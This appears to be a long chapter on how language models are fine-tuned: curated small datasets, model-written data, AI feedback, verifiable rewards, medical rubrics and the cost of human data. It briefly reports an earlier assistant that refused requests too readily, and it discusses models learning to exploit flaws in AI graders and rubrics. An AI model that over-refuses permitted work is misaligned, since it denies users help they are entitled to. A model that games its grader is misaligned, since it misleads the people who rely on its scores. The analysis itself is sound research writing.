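Small datasets can help partly because they leave out poor examples. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Three people compared models trained on the full and filtered sets, using 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered set won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33.

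Training on a random 9,000 examples gave worse results than training on the selected 9,000, so the smaller set's advantage came from which examples it kept. Using only 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples also gave worse results than using all 9,000, though about 6,000 were enough to match the full set. More data therefore helped when it was good, but bad examples did harm. The full set kept one advantage. The larger of the two models tested scored 47.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on everything, and 46.1% after training on the selection.

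These answers came from text-davinci-003, the model called DaVinci003 in LIMA's crowdworker comparisons, rather than from labellers, so the data drew indirectly on human feedback that OpenAI had paid for. But the filter also worked on Dolly, 15,000 examples written by more than 5,000 contributors at the software company Databricks. A model trained on the best 2,996 did better than one trained on all of them, which suggests that a developer could get a better model by discarding most of a mediocre delivery of data.

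### Small sets for mathematical reasoning

In early 2025, two projects tried the same approach on competition mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model Alibaba had already fine-tuned, so their examples were in addition to Alibaba's own fine-tuning data.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and removed those with errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581. They then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. Google's Gemini generated the reasoning and the answers.

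| Additional training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has science questions at doctoral level. The chosen thousand came close to the full set on all three. But the AIME test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem. The researchers' confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one, so the experiment can't rule out that adding the other 58,000 examples helped substantially. A model of the same size from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, trained on 800,000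 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether training on 1,000 could ever match that.

The grading model marked only 53.6% of the chosen answers correct. Training on them still helped, so the trained model probably learned a way of working, such as writing out long solutions and checking them, more than any particular piece of mathematics.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that strong models often failed to solve. They collected candidate solutions from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including DeepSeek's R1. After studying the correct solutions, they concluded that the best ones had more detail at the difficult steps and frequent checks of the results. They then used rules and a language model to select solutions like these.

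The model's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The starting score is ten points below the one in the table above for the same model and exam, which shows how much such results depend on the testing method. Training on 114,000 solutions written by R1 gave 50.2%, and training on 100,000 solutions from another public collection lowered the score to 6.5%. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the 817 examples, it reached only 10.0%. They attribute the difference to the better mathematical and programming data in the newer model's pre-training. A small fine-tuning set may therefore be enough only because of heavy spending on pre-training.

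The s1 and LIMO experiments suggest that a model can learn a way of reasoning from a stronger model with relatively few examples. They don't show that people need to write only 1,000 solutions to teach a model to reason. Gemini wrote all of the s1 solutions, and models supplied many of the candidates for LIMO. DeepSeek had developed R1 with reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. A developer whose model is already the strongest in a subject can't use this approach, because there is no stronger model to copy.

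### Style without accuracy

Copying another model's answers can also produce a model that only looks capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

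The copies came close to ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained copy. But general imitation training lowered the model's score on Natural Questions, which tests facts found in Wikipedia.

| 13-billion-parameter model | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20 |
| After general ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
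| After 6,000 questions and answers of the same kind as the test | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 |

Adding more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pre-training, so their results partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they also undermine the evaluation method that made LIMA look so strong. Crowdworkers who compare answers without checking them may reward a confident tone, so a high preference rate after 1,000 examples doesn't establish that the model is nearly as good as its rivals.

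In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the first model's 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%, apparently because of the first model's chatty style.

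### Skills that improve with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained base models on sets of increasing size and scored them on tests with definite answers. Accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy (%) = a × D^(1/b)

The formula for percentage accuracy is a × D^(1/b), where D is the number of training examples and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives an accuracy of 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b), so the larger b is, the smaller the gain.

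| Task, Llama 3 8B | b | Relative gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 9.5% |
| Questions that need several steps | 7.77 | 9.3% |
| Following detailed instructions, trained on closely matched examples | 11.90 | 6.0% |
| Following detailed instructions, trained on Dolly | 21.12 | 3.3% |
| Programming | 23.43 | 3.0% |

The gains in mathematics are substantial, but each one requires twice as much data as the last. The formula must eventually fail, since it gives a mathematics accuracy above 100% at about 280,000 examples. In programming, a developer would need ten times the data for a relative gain of about 10%.

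The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type. After 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the required format, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. This fits the hypothesis for style, but not the further claim that a small set is enough for everything else. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx worked at or with Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more data helps. But they used public datasets and standard tests, so others can check the result.

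Tests on more recent models have gone both ways:

- *LIMI* (2025) reports an average of 57.2% on tasks such as coding and scientific computing after training on 78 chosen examples, against 40.9% after training on a different set of 10,000.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found no such limit when it trained Qwen3-8B to act as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in several steps. On a sample of software repairs, the model solved 24.3% after 10,000 examples, 26.3% after 31,600 and 39.7% after 100,000.
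- *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained the same model to extract what texts share and where they contradict each other. A quarter of the data brought most of the improvement.

The first two results are compatible. *LIMI* compared sets with different contents, so its result shows mainly that the 78 examples were much better chosen. *OpenThoughts-Agent* increased the amount of one kind of data, which tests the effect of quantity more directly. Extracting passages is also a narrower skill than repairing software, and a model that can already read well may need to learn little more than what to look for. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), which responds to s1 and LIMO, likewise concludes that the size of the fine-tuning set still matters for mathematics.

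### A definition of "superficial"

Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis itself, which doesn't specify how much a model has to learn before fine-tuning stops being superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it by the length of a computer program:

C(T at score δ, given θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T using the model θ

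The program might contain a prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the model. If a short program is enough, the model already had most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length exactly, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find. The lengths of these programs give an upper limit on the true minimum.

In experiments with the models SmolLM3 and Olmo3, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could produce strong results on some of the tasks tested, which were mathematics, translation and following instructions. Getting the best results from a base model usually took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After the developers had fine-tuned the model, much shorter programs reached the same level.

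This explains both sets of findings. A little information produces much of the improvement in a base model, as with LIMA, but the last part of the improvement takes far more, as Raghavendra and colleagues observed. However, the measure counts only the finished program and not the work of finding it, just as the figure of 1,000 examples leaves out the work of choosing them.

### Comparisons for a reliable judge

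None of these small sets was meant to train a reward model, which has to score all kinds of answers, including unusual ones that a language model produces while trying to raise its score. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models on helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 590,000 comparisons instead of 80,000 to go from 72% to 75%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites another project's similar estimate of 1.1% per doubling.

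That rate helps explain why Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540, while their reward models were still improving with 2.9 million comparisons, about half of them collected by Meta. Part of the slow progress is probably due to labellers' mistakes, which even a perfect reward model wouldn't match.

More comparisons may not help with every kind of judgement. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models on 15 million preferences from public forums. The models kept getting better at spotting deceptive answers as the data grew, and the larger models improved at judging answers with a definite right or wrong. More data made no consistent difference on subjective preferences. A reward model might therefore learn from more data to reject the unqualified yes about ibuprofen, without learning whether a given person would prefer a short answer or a long one. Training on the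 forum data first also improved results when models were then trained on smaller sets of human comparisons, so free forum votes may replace some paid comparisons.

### The work of choosing

For the medicines order, the amount of data needed depends on what the developer wants to change. A few hundred demonstrations might teach the model to mention a pharmacist and explain the risk in plain language, though a good prompt could achieve some of this change in manner. Teaching the model to reason through unfamiliar combinations of drugs would probably take thousands of demonstrations, and more if pre-training had covered the subject badly. Training a reward model to reliably tell a sound answer from a merely persuasive one might take tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

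Choosing a small set also costs more per example. At the $171 per accepted demonstration estimated earlier, 1,000 would cost $171,000. If the developer bought 5,000 and kept the best fifth, about the share of Dolly that survived ChatGPT's filter, the 1,000 kept would cost about $860,000, half the price of the full 10,000. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the mental effort of constructing such examples, which is difficult to scale up.

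Programs can do part of this work. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, found that simple measures of how many subjects a set covers and how much information each example contains explained most of the differences in how well models learned from different sets. Such measures can show that a set has too few questions about antibiotics, but not that an answer is wrong, so someone who knows the subject still has to read the answers or at least write a reliable test for them.

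The best examples for one base model may not be the best for the next. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that some kinds of data helped every base model, while the value of others varied a lot between models. The s1 researchers had dropped any question that two particular Qwen models could solve, and a newer model would solve many of the remaining questions. A developer that pays pharmacists to pick the 1,000 most useful demonstrations may have to pay them to choose again when it replaces the base model.

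## Experiments that replace people with models and automatic checks

A developer that has to pay pharmacists again for each new base model has good reason to look for a cheaper alternative. A model can write demonstrations, choose between answers or grade them against a rubric, and for some tasks an ordinary program can check the result. Researchers have tried all of these, and a few have compared them directly with human data.

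### Examples written by a model

A base model often continues a list of requests with more requests, which made GPT-3 a poor assistant but a useful source of prompts. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used this tendency to build a training set from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They repeated four steps:

1. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from people and two from earlier rounds, and had it add new ones.
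2. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks and other tasks.
3. GPT-3 wrote an example for each instruction, with an answer and any input it needed. For classification tasks it wrote the label first. Otherwise it kept producing inputs with the same label, such as correct sentences for a task about spotting grammatical errors.
4. A program discarded faulty examples and instructions that were too similar to existing ones, and added the rest to the pool.

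This produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each one a person had written. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that only 58% had an acceptable answer.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this flawed data still helped a lot. On 252 new tasks, the fine-tuned model's share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points below that of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. However, researchers on the project judged the answers, and later InstructGPT models did better. Many of the wrong answers in the training data were at least in the right format, which may be why they were useful. The s1 model also learned from solutions, almost half of which were wrong.

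Adding more examples brought little improvement beyond about 16,000 instructions. Better answers helped more. Results improved by 10% when a newer InstructGPT model, itself trained on human feedback, rewrote all the answers.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a much larger project. Models generated over 98% of the fine-tuning data, and NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-labelled items, half for supervised fine-tuning and half as preference data for the reward model.

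Mixtral, an openly available model, wrote many of the prompts from lists of topics and keywords, and NVIDIA added real prompts from a public chat service. A model then wrote both the user and assistant turns of short conversations. The reward model scored the conversations, and NVIDIA kept those above a threshold. To create comparisons, NVIDIA had several models respond to each prompt. It used a known answer or a program to pick the better response where it could, and a model otherwise.

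NVIDIA first used a general language model to make these choices. It asked the model about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and kept only the pairs for which the model chose the same answer both times. NVIDIA later switched to the reward model because, on a test of pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the general model only 54%. Through the reward model, 10,000 human-labelled items guided the choice of answers in hundreds of thousands of synthetic comparisons.

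Human judges compared the finished model with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts. They preferred Nemotron 28% of the time and GPT-4 25% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. This is a good result for so little new labelling, but NVIDIA didn't train a second model on human data alone, so we can't tell what the substitution gained or lost. The figure of 20,000 also leaves out the human annotation in the public datasets NVIDIA added and any human work that went into fine-tuning Mixtral. The 98% is a share of examples, around 800,000 of which were for programming.

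### Repeated training on model output

A developer can repeat this cycle, using each model to write data for the next. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that rare content can disappear when models train repeatedly on their own output.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions an uncommon drug interaction, and each new model trains on 1,000 answers from the previous one. The chance that none of those answers mentions the interaction is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, later models can't learn about it from this data. Even if each model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the chance that the interaction has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%.

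Other researchers replied that keeping the original human data in every round prevents this. In the example, the human answer that mentions the interaction would remain in the training data. Selection can also help if the reward model or program keeps good rare answers.

NVIDIA's model improved over successive rounds, and its first version already outperformed Mixtral, which had written its training data. But NVIDIA was also improving the base model, and it kept using human examples and real users' prompts. The users' prompts were useful because they seemed harder than synthetic ones. Mixtral's answers to them scored lower on average. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues expected the smallest gains on uncommon requests, because a base model has seen few examples of them.

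Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. Alpaca, for example, was trained on answers from an OpenAI model. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes Alpaca's use of the Self-Instruct method to write the requests. In September 2026, US agencies alleged that six Chinese firms had copied rivals' models.

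Distillation can save a company a lot of labelling, but partly because it relies on labelling a competitor paid for. It also has the limits seen in the imitation experiments, where models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much more readily than its knowledge.

### Comparisons made by a model

An assistant that Anthropic trained on crowdworkers' red-teaming data refused requests too readily. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a less evasive assistant by replacing all human labels for harm with AI feedback. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a model applied them in two stages.

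In the first stage, the model drafts an answer to the user who wanted to drug a neighbour's dog, criticises it against a principle and revises it, perhaps by explaining the danger and suggesting ways to deal with the noise. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the revised answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and a reward model learns from these choices. Anthropic can change what counts as harmful by editing a principle, without collecting thousands of new comparisons. For helpfulness, Anthropic still used human comparisons.

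The project mixed human and AI preferences, so it didn't test one against the other. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared them at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries and chatbot answers and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same kinds of pairs. The model explained its reasoning, then gave a probability that each answer was better. Models can favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers asked twice, with the order swapped the second time, and averaged the results. If the model gives the ibuprofen warning 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.6.

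The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a small language model. People judged the results.

| Human judges' verdict | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answer judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

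In direct comparisons, judges were evenly split between summaries from models trained on AI feedback and those from models trained on human feedback. For helpful answers, they chose the model trained on AI feedback 52% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

This is strong evidence that a model can replace general crowdworkers on ordinary text. It's weaker evidence about experts, because the human labels set a fairly low standard. The chatbot comparisons came from Anthropic, whose workers had agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. The labelling model had also been tuned to follow instructions, and people still had to judge which method worked.

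In a variation, the labelling model scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time. Direct scoring avoids the problem of comparisons going out of date, since the labelling model always scores the latest answers. But the language model can still learn to exploit the labelling model's mistakes.

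### Dividing comparisons between people and models

Lee and colleagues found that combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone, even though people and models make different mistakes.

Accuracy could depend on how a project divides the work between people and models. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy comparisons but only 50% of hard ones, people are right on 85% of both, and a fifth of comparisons are hard. Giving the easy comparisons to the model and the hard ones to people would get 93% right, compared with 86% for the model alone and 85% for people alone.

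| Who labels 10,000 comparisons | Human labels | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 10,000 | 85% |
| Model only | 0 | 86% |
| People label a random fifth, the model the rest | 2,000 | 86% |
| People label the hard fifth, the model the rest | 2,000 | 93% |

Mixing the labels at random achieves nothing, but sending each comparison to the better judge halves the errors and needs only a fifth of the human labels. To route comparisons this way, a project has to know in advance which ones the model will get wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, attempted a related prediction in medicine, which was to identify the answers that would divide physicians. A model using features such as length and wording scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and one that used the full text did no better than chance. Cases that divide physicians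 aren't always those a model gets wrong, but a routing system would probably look for similar signs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes people and models working on the same comparisons. Models first checked answers to objective questions, then a person read the answers and judged which was better, with help from search engines and chatbots. If the person couldn't tell, the team discarded the pair. The team openly allowed chatbots, which Mercor forbids its contractors to use. This saves time, but people may copy the chatbots' mistakes.

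A small human sample can also help correct a large set of AI labels. If pharmacists prefer the longer of two answers 55% of the time and a model does so 70% of the time, the model is biased toward longer answers, and the project can adjust for that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, cites recent work on when combining human and AI labels can recover people's real preferences.

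### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a verifiable reward can remove the judge altogether. The model writes several answers, a program checks each one, and reinforcement learning makes the correct ones more likely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

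Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem, and four are right. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. Training therefore pushes the model towards the reasoning that led to the right answers, without a person having to write or read that reasoning.

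DeepSeek applied this directly to a base model, with no demonstrations. The rewards came from simple rules that checked the answer or ran the code, and checked that the reasoning was in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well. But the rules didn't reward clear writing, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's text was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese.

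To produce R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added other kinds of data in four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, sets out:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples that showed reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning with rules for accuracy, format and keeping to one language.
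3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, made up of the model's best answers and material on subjects other than reasoning.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, with reward models that scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness.

R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without human demonstrations of reasoning. The later stages show that DeepSeek didn't consider this enough for a product. But they aren't a controlled test of human data, because DeepSeek changed several things at once and models wrote much of the added material.

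Verifiable rewards also move some human work earlier, because someone has to provide problems with known answers or write tests for code. The audits of SWE-bench found that tests approved by three engineers could still reject correct solutions. A program that checks only the final answer will also reward a model that reached it by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes projects that added rubrics to penalise such reasoning in mathematics.

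### Rubrics as rewards

No program can check whether advice about ibuprofen is complete, clear and safe. A rubric breaks that judgement into smaller ones that a model can make. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight

where "met" is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as matching the known answer.

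One of their rubrics concerns a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. A model could therefore get the formula right and still give a risky answer by recommending all 780 at once.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met? |
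|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results correctly | 0.7 | Yes |
| Recognises that the acidity is severe | 0.3 | Yes |
| Covers the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No |

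The answer earns 2.0 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.38. An answer that recommended 150 units and nothing else would earn 1.0 point, a reward of 0.19. Training would therefore favour the dangerous answer over the safe one, because several small merits outweigh one serious error. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. They got their best results by showing a model the whole rubric and having it give one overall score.

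Their tests used OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the 262 physicians who wrote its rubrics came from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Each of the 5,000 health conversations has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that the conversations were largely model-generated. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so unlike the formula above, HealthBench can subtract points for dangerous advice.

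The researchers trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| A model's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A model's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
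| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model had a good answer to work from. The 1.1-point difference between them is too small to mean much, since what seems to be the same set-up scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. Rubrics written without a reference answer were hardly better than a simple rating that used one, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better. The result suggests that an expert can supply either the answer or the rubric, and a model can produce the other.

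The test suited rubric training, because physicians' rubrics also determined the final scores. Gunjal and colleagues worked at the vendor Scale AI, but their results give little reason to pay for handwritten rubrics. Removing the criteria meant to catch common mistakes from the model-written rubrics made no difference to the score, an apparent weakness in those rubrics. The researchers suggest that predicting how a model will fail often takes human intuition and expertise.

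### Errors that no criterion covers

The ibuprofen rubric from earlier has the same weakness. An answer that mentions blood pressure, the kidneys, paracetamol and a pharmacist earns all 25 points, even if it also recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, because no criterion covers the dose.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with rubrics from three medical benchmarks. They had a model insert a single error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, into an otherwise unchanged answer, and graded both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

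On every benchmark, the original and altered versions most often received identical scores. On HealthBench, the original beat the altered version only 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The rubrics favoured the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Wrong doses were among the hardest errors to catch, although clinicians strongly agreed that they mattered.

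The results show that an answer can score high and still contain these errors, but not how often real answers do, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose. The problem is more serious in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning doesn't discourage errors that don't lower the score.

Checking facts separately helps, but it also flags many of the original answers. Farrow and colleagues used a system that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. Among pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had checked whether those claims were wrong, which would require a clinician.

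### AI graders and expert graders

Even a complete rubric needs a reliable grader. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader, and its developers compared the model's judgments with those of physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and reaches 1 when two graders always agree. The score was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 among physicians.

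That means GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1's verdicts are right. Physicians disagree with each other on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, and because "met" is by far the more common verdict, their agreement corrected for chance is low, with a kappa of about 0.38. If physicians' mistakes were independent, a perfect grader would match individual physicians with a macro-F1 of about 0.81, well above GPT-4.1's score.

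Hiring different physicians would probably do little to reduce the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being graded explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but hardly changed when the medicine itself was uncertain. More complete cases might help, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

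Results in law are similar. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model agreed with three legal experts on 79% of individual judgements, with an average kappa of 0.59. Each expert's grading cost about $1.50 per item. At that price, it would cost about $480,000 to have one expert grade 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, which is roughly what Gunjal and colleagues needed for one pass through their medical training set.

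Using several AI graders doesn't solve the problem if they share biases. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another on over 90% of comparisons, more often than people did. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that models acting as judges favoured model output. Training on such judgements would reward answers for resembling a model's writing.

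### The work that remains for people

These experiments show that developers need much less human work per training example than they did in 2022. Models can write ordinary answers, as Meta's did for Llama 3, and compare ordinary text about as well as crowdworkers. But some of the growth in automatic grading doesn't replace human work. One pass through that medical training set involves about 320,000 answers and 2.4 million separate criteria, and no developer would have paid physicians to check them all.

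The work left to people is harder. They write the problems, reference answers and principles, check whether the automatic graders can be trusted, and judge output that neither a program nor a model can yet grade reliably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, from architecture to video editing. Human evaluators compare each model's work with a professional's. The best model matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the benchmark was released. As that share rises, evaluators will need to be skilled enough to find faults in work that looks professional.

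Rubrics could greatly reduce the hours needed for the medicines order. At the 17.7 minutes that clinicians took for each accepted rubric, 10,000 rubrics would take about 2,950 hours, compared with 28,600 for 10,000 demonstrations. The rubric estimate is somewhat low, because the clinicians' rubrics were for grading notes and didn't have to defeat the current model. The developer would also want pharmacists to read some of the highest-scoring answers to look for errors that no criterion covers. If they spent ten minutes on each of 2,000 answers, that would add about 330 hours. The order would then need roughly a ninth of the original hours, but nearly all of them would have to come from people who could recognise a wrong dose without a rubric.

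## What spending and revenue show

A developer that now needs only a ninth as many hours for each order may still spend more on human data if it places many more orders or pays more per hour. Vendors' revenue has grown very quickly. This could mean that vendors are meeting rising demand without much trouble, although people often treat it as proof of a bottleneck.

### Vendors' revenue and the cost of computing

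In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenue of data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with what developers spent on computing to train leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times as large. Zhu and Kang conclude that if this spending trend continues, the supply of good human data will limit progress in AI.

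The two totals cover different things. The computing total includes only each model's final training run, not earlier experiments, failed runs or the cost of building data centres. The revenue total includes everything the vendors sold, whichever model it was for. For example, Google was a Scale AI customer in 2024, but Zhu and Kang name no Google models. Both differences make spending on human data look larger relative to computing. Vendors' revenue also excludes labellers whom developers hire directly, which makes that spending look smaller.

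Scale AI's revenue in 2024 was about $870 million, and Surge's was about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes interview that Huxiu cites. If their combined revenue was 3.1 times the cost of the final training runs of all the models, those runs cost roughly $700 million in total. That is a small part of what developers spend on computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025.

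Epoch AI's figures also allow a fairer test. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from stock market filings, and those for Anthropic come from press reports.

| Company and period | Computing for research and training | All costs other than computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,900 million |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $134 million |
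| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $120 million |

Any data these companies bought should be in the last column, along with salaries, offices and marketing. At each of the three companies, that whole column is smaller than the spending on computing for research and training, so human data was not the largest expense of developing a model there. Human data may still cost more than a model's final training run, which is Zhu and Kang's narrower claim.

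The gap has probably widened since. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. According to Sacra, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, though this includes the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's future computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

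Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workspaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. People design many of the tasks, so buying environments is now one of the main ways developers pay for human expertise. A billion dollars is about a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on computing in those nine months.

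Human data can be a bottleneck even if it accounts for a small share of a developer's budget. The small share suggests only that price isn't what stops the largest developers from buying more. A company with OpenAI's computing budget would have good reason to buy another $1 billion of good data if it would noticeably improve a model and someone could deliver it.

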